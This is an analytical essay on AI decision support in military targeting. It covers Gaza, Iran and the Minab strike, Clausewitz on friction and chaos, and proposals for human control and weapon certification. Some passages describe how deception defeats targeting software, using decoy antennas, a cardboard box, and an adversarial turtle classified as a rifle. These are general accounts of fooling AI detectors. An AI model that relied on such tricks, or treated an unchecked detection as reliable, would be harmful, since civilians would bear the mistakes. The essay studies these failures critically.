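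Abraham's sources told him that by the spring of 2024 the Israeli army had stopped generating junior militants in Gaza as targets in bulk for attacks on their homes, partly because of American pressure. If so, commanders could change the pace under pressure, though by then Israel had destroyed or damaged most homes in Gaza. In Iran, the rate of American strikes dropped after the first day, but there is no sign that staff then spent longer checking each target.

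Ukrainian drone makers interviewed by Air Force Times are cautious about automatic targeting because of its limits and the danger of hitting the wrong thing. One said that it captures fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. They are cautious even though both sides in the war adapt quickly and have no time to spare, which might seem to make Ukraine the likeliest place for people to be pushed out of targeting decisions. Their restraint comes from the software's poor performance, so it may not last if the software improves.

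The 20-second reviews in Gaza and the target lists that took minutes instead of hours before the Iran war contrast with these examples. In the Iran case, the Pentagon had also cut the staff whose job was to look for civilians. In both wars, the time saved could have gone into deliberation, but the public evidence suggests that most of it went into more targets. In September 2026, witnesses at a US House hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). One researcher said that an approval button proves little when systems produce output faster than an operator can assess it.

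### What outsiders cannot check

On the night of 2 February 2024, American aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said that month that machine-learning algorithms had helped identify the targets. Airwars, which investigates civilian harm, calls this the first such public statement about specific American strikes. Yet Hehir writes that when the Pentagon was asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq that year, it said it could not determine whether AI had been used.

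So the military could credit AI with a night's work in general but be unable to say whether it contributed to a particular death. The explanation may be innocent, since software that highlights parts of an image leaves no obvious trace once an analyst has copied a set of coordinates into another file. But without a trace, nobody can work out whether targets that AI helped to find are wrong more or less often than others. That makes it hard to test either the advocates' claim that decision support reduces mistakes in war or the critics' claim that it multiplies them.

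Minab has the same problem. Investigators submitted their report in April 2026, and in October advisers to the defence secretary were planning to withhold it until after the November elections, The Straits Times reports. The House version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the armed services committee. FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* reports that in late October two senior Democrats were still asking whether the military had killed the children on the advice of a chatbot. No published finding indicates that a chatbot recommended the strike, though the two Democrats treat it as an example of AI misuse in their letter.

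CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* recommends that operators, commanders and legal advisers document their decisions in a form that independent reviewers can trace. A useful targeting log would record where each nomination came from, who looked at it and for how long, what material they opened, and what investigators later found at the site.

An approval rate alone would not show whether officers are checking the software's nominations. If they approve 98 of every 100, the software may be very good, or the officers may have stopped looking. Airports test whether baggage screeners are paying attention by inserting false images of weapons into the X-rays and counting how many the screeners catch.

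## Chance, friction and deception in war

Planted images test only whether airport screeners spot weapons the airport already knows about, but an enemy will try something the tests did not include. Premise 5 of the combined claim is that decision support keeps correcting errors, and people keep control, despite the novelty and deception of war. Johnson objects that war is too chaotic for this, but "chaos" can mean at least four things, some of which are much harder for software to handle than others.

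Small differences can have large effects. For example, a lorry breaks down on a bridge, the column behind it halts, and an attack planned for darkness begins in daylight. Some events have no precedent, like the first use of a new weapon. An enemy can adapt and deceive, for example by moving a command post into a cellar and putting its antennas on a bakery. War also involves constant friction, meaning ordinary accidents and errors such as the data link failure before the Kunduz strike.

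Armed forces can train against friction, and a program that checks coordinates against a no-strike list removes a little of it. Past data helps with breakdowns because they recur, but it is little help with unprecedented events. An adaptive enemy can even exploit reliance on past data by learning which signs the software looks for and faking them.

### Clausewitz's wrestlers

Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian officer who fought against Napoleon, examined these problems in *On War*, left unfinished at his death in 1831. He wrote that everything in war is simple, but "the simplest thing is difficult". An army consists of individuals, and even the least important of them can delay an order or get it wrong. He called the combined effect of such incidents friction.

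In *Clausewitz, Nonlinearity and the Unpredictability of War*, the historian Alan Beyerchen (1992) finds two ideas in the word "friction": resistance, which wears an army down, and noise, which garbles orders on their way down the ranks and distorts reports on their way up. On this reading, the "fog" of war comes more from distorted and excessive information than from a shortage. Decision support should help with the excess, but it helps less with distortion, because a program that combines 20 reports also combines their mistakes.

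Clausewitz also stressed that the opponent reacts. He suggested imagining war as two wrestlers, who hold positions that neither could hold alone, so studying only one of them can't explain the position. A forecast of how an enemy will defend a town has the same problem, since the enemy is also forecasting the attack and may change the defence.

Clausewitz thought war resembled a game of cards more than any other human activity. Knowing the odds helps a card player, but she also has to read people who want to mislead her.

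Beyerchen argues that Clausewitz understood war as nonlinear. In a linear system, effects are proportional to causes and the whole equals the sum of its parts. Shelling an empty road is roughly linear if twice as many shells make twice as many craters. A major defeat is nonlinear because it lowers morale, which leads soldiers to desert, which lowers morale further.

Beyerchen explains the role of chance using three kinds described by the mathematician Henri Poincaré. The first comes from a great many small causes, and statistics can deal with it. The second comes from a tiny cause that grows. The third comes from the habit of dividing the world into parts and studying each alone, which leaves people surprised when the parts affect each other. For example, one staff might mark a bridge as an enemy supply route while another plans to evacuate civilians across it. Software that has only the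 first staff's data would also miss the evacuation plan.

Beyerchen doesn't claim that Clausewitz anticipated chaos theory. *War Is the Storm* (2022), an article in the *US Naval War College Review*, goes further and puts complexity at the core of Clausewitz's theory. Even if that is right, a book from the 1830s can suggest where to look for errors in a modern targeting cycle but can't establish how quickly they grow.

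### How a small difference grows

Take a number $x$ between 0 and 1, replace it with $4x(1-x)$, and repeat. The rule involves no luck at all. Here is what happens to two numbers that start one thousandth apart:

| Step | Starting at 0.300 | Starting at 0.301 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.301 |
| 2 | 0.538 | 0.533 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.018 |
| 6 | 0.321 | 0.258 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.719 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.620 |

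The sequences stay close for four steps and have parted company by the eighth. On average the gap doubles at each step, so if someone measures the starting number with an error of $\varepsilon$, her forecast lasts for about

$$n \approx \log_2 \frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

steps. An error of one thousandth gives her about ten. If she measures a thousand times more precisely, she gains only ten more.

Mathematicians call this chaos. Edward Lorenz came across it in the early 1960s in a computer model of the weather, and it is popularly known as the butterfly effect. If parts of war behave like this, better sensors will extend forecasts by much less than their buyers may expect.

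But nobody has measured how fast errors grow in a war, and many of them probably shrink. A late lorry usually means one late delivery. Much about the rule is also predictable. The first few steps are easy to predict, and for almost any starting point, about a fifth of the values lie above 0.9 in the long run. Similarly, a logistics officer may not know which lorry will break down but still know how many spare engines to order.

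Many of the questions that decision support answers are about present facts, such as whether a building is a command post. How small differences will grow doesn't affect that answer, but it might affect whether the enemy retaliates or negotiates after the building is destroyed.

Chaos is also no reason to prefer human judgement to computers. Weather is the classic chaotic system, and forecasters do much worse without computers.

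### Johnson's argument from the OODA loop

Johnson makes his case about chaos most fully in his 2022 article on the OODA loop, a model of conflict by the American fighter pilot John Boyd. For example, a pilot observes another aircraft turning, orients by working out what the turn means, decides on a manoeuvre, and acts, then starts the cycle again. In the popular version of the model, the side that completes the cycle faster wins.

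Johnson thinks this misses the most important part, which in Boyd's fuller version is orientation. Orientation draws on inheritance, culture, experience and new information, and it affects what the pilot notices. The crew of the Vincennes expected an attack and thought they saw one, so a faster cycle would only have led them to fire sooner.

Johnson acknowledges that critics call the loop too simple, unoriginal and impossible to test, and he treats it as a helpful analogy. The analogy is a good reason to ask whether software has anything like orientation, but it can't prove that software does or doesn't.

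He answers that machine learning infers from past data and gets worse where the data is sparse, poor or manipulated. In the extreme case, nuclear war, nobody has data on how two nuclear powers behave once they start using nuclear weapons on each other, so developers would have to train a system on simulations, which depend on guesses about that behavior.

He also calls these algorithms "linear", which is misleading because neural networks are mathematically nonlinear. A network could learn the rule $4x(1-x)$ from examples and would still fail to forecast the twentieth step from a rough starting value. The problem he describes comes from training on a fixed set of past cases.

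Charles Perrow, an American sociologist who studied accidents, called a system complex if its parts interact in ways that people can't foresee, and tightly coupled if each step follows the last with little slack. A university is loosely coupled, because there is time to put things right if a lecture goes wrong. Complex systems need people on the spot who can improvise, while tightly coupled ones need central control that can react at once. These needs conflict in a system that is both complex and tightly coupled.

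Targeting could become such a system. Suppose a false detection passes to a program that ranks targets, then to one that assigns aircraft, and a bomb falls eight minutes later, with each person involved having seen only one screen. Coupling depends at least as much on how people connect the algorithms as on the algorithms themselves, which Johnson describes as tightly coupled. A commander can loosen the system by putting an hour between the recommendation and the strike, though the tempo argument is a reason not to. Minab doesn't fit Perrow's pattern well, because the wrong label stayed in the database for years and staff had plenty of time to correct it.

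Johnson also argues that armed forces can't contain the effects of AI by restricting it to tactical decisions, because tactical decisions have strategic effects. He uses the term "strategic corporal", from General Charles Krulak of the US Marine Corps, for a junior leader whose choices can affect a whole war. With AI, this corporal would also have to judge whether a prediction is reliable and whether the system needs recalibrating, possibly under fire.

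Meanwhile, senior officers with live data are tempted to become "tactical generals" who direct small units from far away. Junior officers then get less practice at making decisions, a skill they will need if an enemy jams the link to headquarters. Johnson fears for "mission command", the practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them decide how. He admits that nobody knows how the two tendencies would interact.

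This is a sensible worry about organisations, but he offers little evidence that AI has had these effects. Small decisions also had strategic consequences before AI, as in the Vincennes case. Software may repeat a mistake more widely, since it can send the same wrong recommendation to many units in one morning.

Johnson's remedy for the machine's weakness is human "genius", Clausewitz's term for a commander's ability to see what matters when information is confused. Johnson adds that people can infer the best explanation for something unexpected, reflect on their own thinking and use rules of thumb where data is lacking. He concludes that AI makes these abilities more important while giving people fewer chances to use them. Yet he grants that rules of thumb produce biases and blind spots, so his remedy relies on the same human judgement that AI was supposed to correct.

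### Snow, dummy antennas and a cardboard box

Johnson's point about past data has good technical support. Maven's models, for instance, did badly in jungle and snow. Viveros Álvarez calls this brittleness, meaning that a system fails on data unlike its training data.

Tests can hide the weakness if they resemble the training data. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how Google's Gemini 3 handled the foundation's reasoning puzzles, in which numbers stand for colours on a grid. The instructions did not say which number stood for which colour, but the model used the right colours in its reasoning. It had probably met a lot of this material in training, so its score may partly reflect familiarity. Similarly, an army that tests a detector on pictures from the same valley as the training pictures would learn little about how well it works in the next valley.

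Deception makes matters worse. Suppose a city has 10,000 buildings, 100 of them command posts. Rooftop antennas stand on 80% of the command posts and 2% of the other buildings. Software that flags every antenna raises 80 true alarms and 198 false ones, so 29% of its alarms are right. The enemy then takes the antennas off half of those posts and puts up dummies until 12% of the other buildings have one. Now there are 40 true alarms and 1,188 false ones, and the share that are right is

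$$\frac{40}{40+1188} \approx 3\%.$$

The screen may still show 29%, because that figure was correct for the developers' data. Staff also have more than four times as many alarms to check, and nearly all the extra ones are for homes or shops.

Retraining the model overnight could deal with snow because snow doesn't react to the change, but an enemy that has moved its antennas can move them again. The enemy may also learn what the software now looks for by watching which buildings are bombed.

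Simple tricks that would fool few people can defeat machines. In his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, Paul Scharre describes how engineers trained a system to detect people by having US Marines walk around it for several days. Eight Marines then tried to reach it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. The system detected none of the eight. In 2018, researchers 3D-printed a turtle that image-recognition software classified as a rifle from most angles. They had full access to the software, which an enemy usually lacks but might gain by capturing equipment.

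Viveros Álvarez warns that such inputs could make civilian buildings look like military ones to a targeting system. She gives no measurements, and the laboratory results with the turtle don't show how often such inputs would work in war. The Ukrainian drone maker's complaint about automatic targeting suggests that ordinary camouflage may matter more at present.

The cardboard box example is a good argument for keeping a person in the decision, because an officer who looks at the video will wonder why a box is crossing a field. But she has to see the video to notice this. If her screen shows only a map with no detections on it, she can't catch what the software missed.

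Good decoys fool both software and the people who check it. In 2022 Ukrainian officials told the Washington Post that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. The officials had an interest in claiming this, but the tactic is old and often works. A person who checks the software's identification against the same picture will probably agree with it.

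### Whether people do better with the unexpected

Chance, friction and deception weaken the combined claim only if people handle them better than AI does. An unprecedented event is new to the officer too. Small errors grow and make her forecasts unreliable along with the computer's, and for most of history armies aimed their deceptions at people. Johnson needs evidence of how people perform in chaotic conditions to justify preferring their judgement.

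Even experienced commanders can be deceived. In 1944 the Allies used dummy equipment, false radio traffic and double agents to suggest that the main landing in France would come near Calais. The German commanders had long experience of war and presumably some had genius, but they kept strong forces near Calais for weeks after the landings in Normandy.

Critics of automation most often favor the example of Stanislav Petrov, who in 1983 doubted a computer's false warning of a missile attack, a situation he had never faced. The captain of the USS Vincennes also faced an unfamiliar situation in 1988, and he mistakenly ordered the shooting down of an airliner. People remember both cases because the outcomes were so dramatic, which makes them a poor sample of how people judge unfamiliar situations.

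Starting in the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics. On average, the experts did worse than simple rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue. In later forecasting tournaments some people did consistently well, but they could take their time, look things up and revise their answers, which an officer with ten seconds to decide cannot do.

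In the 1950s, another psychologist, Paul Meehl, gave a short argument for letting people override a formula. A formula may predict very accurately whether a certain man will go to the cinema tonight, but someone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore it. War often brings sudden changes of this kind, such as a ceasefire that began an hour ago or a barracks that opened as a clinic yesterday. A person may hear about them before anyone enters them in a database.

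Meehl and his colleagues also reported that people who are free to overrule a formula tend to find too many exceptions and end up less accurate than the formula alone. This seems to be the most useful evidence on the question. People have an advantage when they know a decisive fact that the software lacks, but they are bad at telling such a fact from a hunch.

The Air Force's planning trial in Las Vegas is the closest thing to a military comparison of people and AI, and the best AI tool easily beat the human planners. But only the people had to cope with unfamiliar material, because the company had prepared the data for its tool, and neither the planners nor the tool faced an enemy trying to deceive them. A better trial would test both on cases with planted decoys, changes in the enemy's habits and one important new fact.

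### From 0.50% to 62.7% in six months

Johnson limited his article to narrow systems, which do one task and learn from fixed data. Some of his broader statements about machines and novelty have become less accurate since 2022. The evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple video games that tests whether an AI can adapt to unfamiliar surroundings without being told the rules or the goal. When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, the best of the leading AI models scored 0.50%.

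ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in September on the standard set-up, where a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with an adapter that also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests, and in those runs it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that a newer model was the first to score 100%. That score is comparable with 62.7% only if it came from the standard set-up.

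According to *Schema* (2026), these scores combine the levels a model completes with how few actions it needs compared with people, and later levels count for more. The scores are therefore not shares of games solved, and a model that finishes a game with many wasted actions can still score badly. The rise suggests that models have become much better at working out an unfamiliar system quickly, which makes it hard to argue that machines in general can't handle anything new.

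Performance on ARC Prize's test games isn't evidence about combat. Nothing in the games changes while the model thinks, so it can take any amount of time over each move. The grid it receives is complete and accurate. The designers made sure people could solve every game, and the first level of each is an easy introduction. One game has guards and moving patrols, but they follow fixed rules and don't study the player to mislead it. ARC Prize says the test is narrow and doesn't represent the open-endedness of the real world.

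The models that play these games are also very different from a detector that draws boxes on drone video. An army could add a language model to its detectors to flag anything that looks odd. The model might do this well, but the army couldn't tell that from a score on ARC-AGI-3.

The foundation's paper gives another reason for caution. It says AI can automate work where the model knows enough about the field and the field provides exact feedback on what is correct. The paper came out before Astra and may already underestimate what models can do. But targeting seldom provides the kind of immediate feedback that a game gives when the player wins a level.

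### Rockets and intentions

Clausewitz thought that some things in war were predictable. Beyerchen says that he looked for conditions under which effects follow causes in an orderly way, but usually warned that these conditions were narrow. Some decision-support tasks meet such conditions. One is predicting the path of an unguided rocket, which follows the laws of motion for the 20 seconds it is in the air. Ranking aircraft by fuel and distance, comparing last week's photograph with today's and checking coordinates against a list are also bounded tasks, with stable rules and answers that somebody can check.

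Premise 5 is fairly safe to accept for tasks like these, even in a chaotic war. The enemy can still change a task so that it falls outside its bounds, for example by building rockets that change course, so someone has to keep checking that the conditions hold.

Identifying a command post is harder. A correct answer exists, and software may be good at finding it in the first week. After that, its accuracy depends on how quickly the enemy learns and how often staff compare its answers with what was in the buildings. A force that can't make this comparison shouldn't assume that the software is still as accurate as it was last month.

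Johnson's objection is much stronger where a commander has to judge intent. Suppose an enemy brigade moves towards a river. It may be preparing to attack, exercising or bluffing, or its general may be undecided. There are few similar cases to learn from, and the general knows that someone is watching. If software displays "70% likely to attack", it is hard to say what the 70% is a share of. The commander's own guess may be no better. Software could still help her by listing explanations she hasn't considered, as long as nobody treats the list as a measure of how likely each one is.

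Johnson asks which interests a state should sacrifice its soldiers' lives for, and when it should sue for peace or de-escalate. More data would not answer these questions of purpose, because they require judgement, and software offers prediction. They would remain even if war were perfectly predictable, so the case for having humans decide them doesn't depend on war being chaotic.

Intentions can also change in response to what the other side does. A government that sees the brigade moving can ask why, or pull its own troops back a few kilometres and see whether the brigade stops.

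## Proposals for keeping both, or for moving control elsewhere

A government can ask why a brigade is moving only if its own forces leave it time. Most proposals for resolving the conflict between correcting human failings and keeping human control are about where to find that time. To protect the judgment of the officer who approves an attack, some writers want to slow her work, give her better information or send her fewer targets. Others want people to make their judgments before the fighting starts and then let the weapon act without them. To support the claim that both correction and control are possible, a proposal has to keep the software's improvements and leave someone in a position to judge an attack.

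### Software that saves time, and checks that use it up

*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) extends a standard written for autonomous weapons to cover decision support. It starts from two situations in which people have too little time.

In nuclear early warning, a missile's flight time, usually less than 30 minutes, limits how long leaders have to decide. Supporters of AI expect it to interpret sensor data faster than people can, which would give leaders more time. Suppose a missile is due in 25 minutes and staff need eight to interpret the data, leaving the president 17. Software needs one minute, but staff must check its output because nobody should start a nuclear war on the basis of one program. If the check takes four minutes, the president has 20 minutes to decide, but if it takes nine, she has 15, which is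 less than she would have without the software.

Amoroso and colleagues give three reasons to expect that staff will be slow to check a system's alarms. A system's accuracy over many tests doesn't show whether it is right this time. It can make mistakes that no person looking at the same data would make. It is opaque, so staff need extra time to work out why it raised the alarm. These are good reasons to doubt that software will save much time. But people who interpret radar by hand also make mistakes, and somebody has to check their warnings too. Staff can also check an alarm while the president is talking to her advisers. So software could still save some time, though this is uncertain.

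In Gaza, according to Yuval Abraham's sources, commanders created the shortage of time themselves. One source said that superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated. Amoroso and colleagues add that an officer who wrongly overrides the software will take the blame personally, while one who accepts a bad recommendation can blame the software. The option to reject a recommendation gives officers little control if using it can end their careers.

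They also argue that because Lavender was reportedly wrong about 10% of the time, Israel accepted the virtual certainty of attacking people it may not lawfully attack. This argument is too broad, because any army that carries out thousands of attacks can be virtually certain that some will hit the wrong people, with or without software. Their other legal argument is stronger. If officers spent 20 seconds confirming that a target was male, they skipped feasible checks, and the law requires feasible precautions.

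The two situations need different remedies because a commander can end the pressure in a targeting office by dropping the quota, but nobody can slow down a missile.

### What extended control would require

Amoroso and colleagues say decision support must leave the people who decide able to assess whether the software's reports are true, form a considered judgement of its recommendations, estimate what an attack would do, and filter the software's advice. The ability to filter matters for the analyst who sees five reports out of 20, because the software does the filtering for her.

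They propose three measures:

- Designers should slow the process down at decisions with high stakes, and warn users when they are likely to rely on the software too much.
- Armed forces should settle who is responsible for what, from design to use.
- Training should teach scepticism about the software as well as how to operate it.

The training would also have to address selective adherence, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when it matches one's own stereotypes. An officer might question most of the software's output but still accept its classification of a man as a threat if he belongs to a group she already suspects. Decision support would then reinforce the bias it was meant to correct.

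A force can slow down only some decisions and keep most of the gain in speed. Two officers can review 80 nominations in a shift at ten minutes each. If the system holds eight of the most serious cases for an hour of review each, the work rises from about 13 hours to 20, and the force needs a third officer. But somebody has to pick the right eight cases, and the school in Minab would probably not have been among them.

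The measures would be voluntary unless states wrote them into law. Amoroso and colleagues would prefer a treaty but, given relations between the major powers, suggest national doctrine and military manuals as the second-best option. An army that adopted the measures alone would still face the tempo argument.

### Johnson's safeguards and Summers's division of labour

Johnson's article on crises, published in *International Affairs* in January 2026, proposes safeguards and an ethical framework for decision support. The framework combines rules that nobody may break, a weighing of consequences, and the example of people whose judgement others admire. A no-strike list is one such rule, and an estimate of civilian deaths helps in weighing consequences. The three parts can conflict in ways that philosophers have debated for centuries, and an officer with ten seconds to decide will not resolve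 those conflicts. The framework is more useful to the people who write doctrine and design displays.

Mandatory overrides protect the officer's power to stop an attack, but they don't give her the time or understanding to use it well, so Johnson also wants context-specific training and ways to match users' trust to what a system deserves. In a related conference paper from June 2026, Johnson adds tiered overrides, logs of dissent and audit trails. With tiers, one officer might be able to stop a strike on her own, while going ahead despite a civilian-harm warning might need a second signature. This would slow the more dangerous decision without delaying an officer who wants to stop the strike.

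A log of dissent could help with the problem of blame. An officer who recorded her doubts about a building would have evidence on her side if the strike went wrong, or if she rejected the target and it turned out to be real. Johnson also proposes counting how often people override the system, but that number is easy to misuse. If superiors decide that a healthy rate is 5%, officers can reach it by rejecting a few unimportant targets.

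Dan Summers, whose War on the Rocks article supplied the example of the enemy commander in secret ceasefire talks, doubts that Western forces can maintain their current oversight at the speed AI allows. He wants allied governments to decide which judgements will stay human before they finish integrating AI into their targeting. His reasons are partly strategic. He argues that restraint holds alliances together and keeps voters' consent, so a force that loses it through automation also loses an advantage over its rivals.

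In the targeting cycle, this would probably mean that software does more of the preparation while people still decide whether a lawful attack is wise. Summers suggests that AI could bring up relevant precedents and warn when a strike would offend a coalition partner. People could then spend less time assembling files and more time on the hard cases.

The difficulty is recognising a hard case. Summers himself warns of a "triage trap", in which software determines which options a commander sees. A secret diplomatic back channel will not be in the targeting database, so nothing on the screen will show that the commander being targeted is different from the others. Summers also describes the law of war as relatively well defined compared with questions of policy. This is true of the no-strike list but less true of proportionality.

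His boundary can also move, because he expects people to hand over more as AI improves, though at different rates for different judgements. He thinks governments will need to trust the technology more than they now find comfortable. An agreement of this kind needs a rule for who decides that the technology has improved enough, because otherwise the decision may fall to the officer under most pressure to attack quickly.

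### Fewer targets per officer, and a second source

A limit on tempo is simpler. A force could cap the number of attacks that one officer may approve in a shift, and add officers when it wants more attacks. Central Command generated roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of operations against Iran, according to Kane and Chaudhry (2026) in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. If each target took ten minutes to review, 21 officers could review them all in one eight-hour shift. That is a small burden for fixed targets. For a launcher that hides within 15 minutes, any wait for approval may be too long, so a sensible cap would treat the two kinds of target differently.

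An independent check before approval takes extra work but need not add much delay, because staff can do it while others prepare the strike. *AI In The Line Of Fire*, an article about nuclear decisions, recommends comparing AI assessments with human intelligence and diplomatic considerations. It opens with a fictional president whose AI adviser recommends a demonstration strike with a tactical nuclear weapon, and estimates a 73.7% chance of deterrence and a 14.2% risk of escalation. An independent check would show the president that there is no second source for those numbers.

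The second source has to actually be independent of the first. A second program that read the same database would have repeated the mistake at Minab, but a person who looked at a recent satellite image without first seeing the label might have caught it.

Together, these proposals can keep a good part of the benefit of AI decision support where targets don't move and the force has enough staff. They help least in urgent attacks, where software could save the most time and people's judgment is worst.

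### Deciding before the battle

Heller thinks supervision is the wrong thing to strengthen because, in his view, a person supervising a weapon has nearly all the weaknesses of a soldier in combat and some extra ones. He cites research that found excessive trust in machines among both experts and novices, in teams and individuals, even after warnings. Too little trust is also dangerous. His example is the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which collided with a tanker in 2017 after its captain refused to trust a new navigation system because it was "glitchy". This is weak evidence of bias, since doubting a glitchy system is reasonable, but it shows that a person can't supervise a machine well without a good way to tell when it is working.

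Heller also describes a dilemma for supervisors. Watching constantly exhausts them, but if they relax, they must suddenly concentrate when the weapon selects a target, which is when people are especially likely to make errors. Swarms, groups of small weapons that share information and coordinate their own attacks, would make this worse. He doubts that anyone could follow the choices of even one such weapon, let alone dozens.

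Some critics accept much of this and conclude that states should ban any weapon that people can't meaningfully control. Heller replies that the conclusion follows only if losing control leads to more unnecessary deaths. He expects fewer, because "humans are the problem, not the solution".

He would replace control of each attack with meaningful human certification, an idea he takes from Cummings. Before the attack, people would choose a lawful target, group of targets or class of targets, and establish that the weapon can carry out the mission at least as well as human soldiers would. Certification includes the officer who activates the weapon for a particular mission, so it is more than a factory inspection.

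Heller's main argument is about timing. Programmers and the people who activate weapons share soldiers' limits "to some extent", he concedes, but they decide in the calm before combat. Four premises have to be true for this to justify removing the supervisor:

1. People judge better before a battle than during it.
2. They can describe lawful targets well enough in advance.
3. Tests predict how the weapon will behave in use.
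4. Nothing important changes between activation and attack, or the weapon responds properly if it does.

Heller's evidence on fear and fatigue supports only the first.

### Three more arguments for moving control

Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, raises a problem that testing creates. Her example is CODE, an American project for drones that cooperate under one person's supervision. The operator draws a box on the map for the drones to search, confirms the targets they find and accepts the plan of attack, and so appears to have control at three points. But developers test such a system with its operators, and when operators wrongly reject sound recommendations, the developers change the training or the display until the operators accept them.

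Suppose test staff distrust the software whenever a legitimate target stands beside something that only looks like a school bus. The developers remove that object from the display, and the test results improve. The operator still confirms every target, but the developers have designed the display to make her agree. Worse, she would no longer see a real school bus. A better test would include some wrong recommendations and count rejecting them as a success, so developers would have to keep the information operators need to reject them.

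Davidovic also argues that, if the information is equally good, an operator who picks one target is morally no different from one who draws a box and defines the targets inside it. An operator might fire at a man in enemy uniform who is approaching a base with a rocket launcher, and a base-defence system might fire at anyone who meets the same description. The comparison is persuasive when both decisions happen at the same moment. But if the operator wrote the description at noon and the man drops the launcher at three o'clock to surrender, the information is no longer equally good. The designers could exclude anyone who is surrendering, but the system would then have to recognise surrender.

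Davidovic thinks a person should keep approving each target if evidence shows that the system works better that way. She is also open to not using AI at all in some cases, such as weapons that identify people by their faces. She worries that a show of control will distract governments from better safeguards.

Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, goes further and argues that people can meaningfully control a weapon that nobody can watch or recall after launch. He borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon applies them. In his view, control requires a competent person in the policy loop.

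His main example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and vibrations in the ground. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle. An officer who knows this can keep it away from construction sites, launch it at night when farmers are at home, and limit its range and the hours it stays active. She can require several sensors to agree before it attacks. If each of three sensors recognises a tank 90% of the time and mistakes a bulldozer for one 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, requiring all three to agree cuts the mistakes to one bulldozer in 1,000 but finds only 73% of the tanks. In practice the errors would not be independent, because a bulldozer, like a tank, is large, loud and heavy. Keeping the weapon away from bulldozers is therefore the more dependable precaution.

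Wood compares this kind of control to setting a thermostat. If he sets it in the morning and forgets that a sick colleague needs a warmer room, he has been careless, but he did control the temperature. He even says that someone who fires blindly into the air controls the weapon and is using that control criminally. His standard is therefore easier to meet than Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's. It establishes who is answerable for an attack, but doesn't ensure that the attack could be stopped if circumstances changed, such as when a family arrives.

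He assumes that the people involved act in good faith and that the weapon doesn't learn in the field. The second assumption matters because a weapon that changed its own rules during a mission would no longer follow the ones its user set.

Michael Santoro, a management scholar, makes a related argument in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, where he calls late human overrides the least trustworthy way to correct an algorithm's errors in combat. In one example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and a white van appears. Defenders of human judgement say that a soldier can read the context, such as how the van moves and whether that is normal for the area. Santoro answers that if these signs are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle build them into a model. He argues that if the soldier is instead relying on a hunch formed under stress, nobody should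 trust it with lives.

He applies the same reasoning to novel situations, which are new to the soldier too. He also thinks leaders should set a policy in advance for balancing the risk of missing a real threat against the risk of attacking a harmless van, and answer for it, instead of leaving each soldier to decide.

Santoro rejects an override only when the person is under extreme time pressure and has no more information than the system. His objection doesn't cover an officer who has just heard that the van belongs to a clinic. His argument also depends on the words "in principle", because a sign that engineers could include doesn't help until they include it. And a single balance can't suit every case, since a van outside a hospital calls for more certainty than one on an empty road. Leaders can write different rules for the two, but only for places and circumstances they have thought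 of.

### When the certificate no longer fits

Testing provides less assurance than it seems to, even under perfect conditions. Suppose a weapon completes $n$ independent trials without a wrongful attack. The highest error rate $p$ that would still produce such a clean record one time in 20 satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 300 trials without an error, the true error rate could still be 1%, or ten wrongful attacks in 1,000. Testers would need about 30,000 error-free trials to rule out a rate above one in 10,000 with the same confidence. Both figures assume that the trials resemble the war. If the enemy starts putting antennas on civilian buildings such as bakeries, the number of earlier trials hardly matters.

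Defenders can reply that nobody certifies soldiers to this standard, and that Heller asks only for a weapon at least as good as soldiers. That is fair, but the comparison must then include the difficult conditions in which soldiers might do better. Filler puts the requirement in legal terms, arguing that the law requires commanders to foresee reasonably well what their weapons will do, but doesn't require the weapons to have intentions. A useful certificate would therefore state where, when and against what the weapon is predictable, as Wood's limits on the anti-tank weapon do.

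The people who certify weapons also have biases and face pressures. A company wants to sell the weapon, a programme office wants to deliver it on time, and a general may want it before a war he expects. Being calm makes people less likely to panic but does little to curb their ambition. American planners were calm when they decided to measure success in Vietnam by counting the dead. Calm people can also be careless, as the uncorrected label at Minab showed.

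Armed forces already distinguish honest mistakes from negligence and deliberate wrongdoing. Santoro's partial answer is to apply the same distinctions to engineers, testers and procurement officers, so that a tester who ignored a known fault could face punishment. Outside testers with no stake in the sale would also help. Both measures seem more practical before a battle than during one, which supports Heller's preference for early decisions.

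Updates are harder to deal with. If engineers can retrain a failing model overnight, as Maven's engineers did, but certification takes six weeks, the force must use either an uncertified model or one it knows is failing. Engineers could rerun a stored set of difficult cases after every change and save full certification for larger changes. This would catch old errors that returned but might miss new ones.

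A refusal to certify can also go out of date, so any verdict about what machines can do should include the date it was made. Engelsberg Ideas' *Drone warfare with a moral code* describes a policy commission that concluded in 2014 that nobody could program lethal autonomous weapons for ground operations to comply with the Geneva Conventions, given the machine learning of the time.

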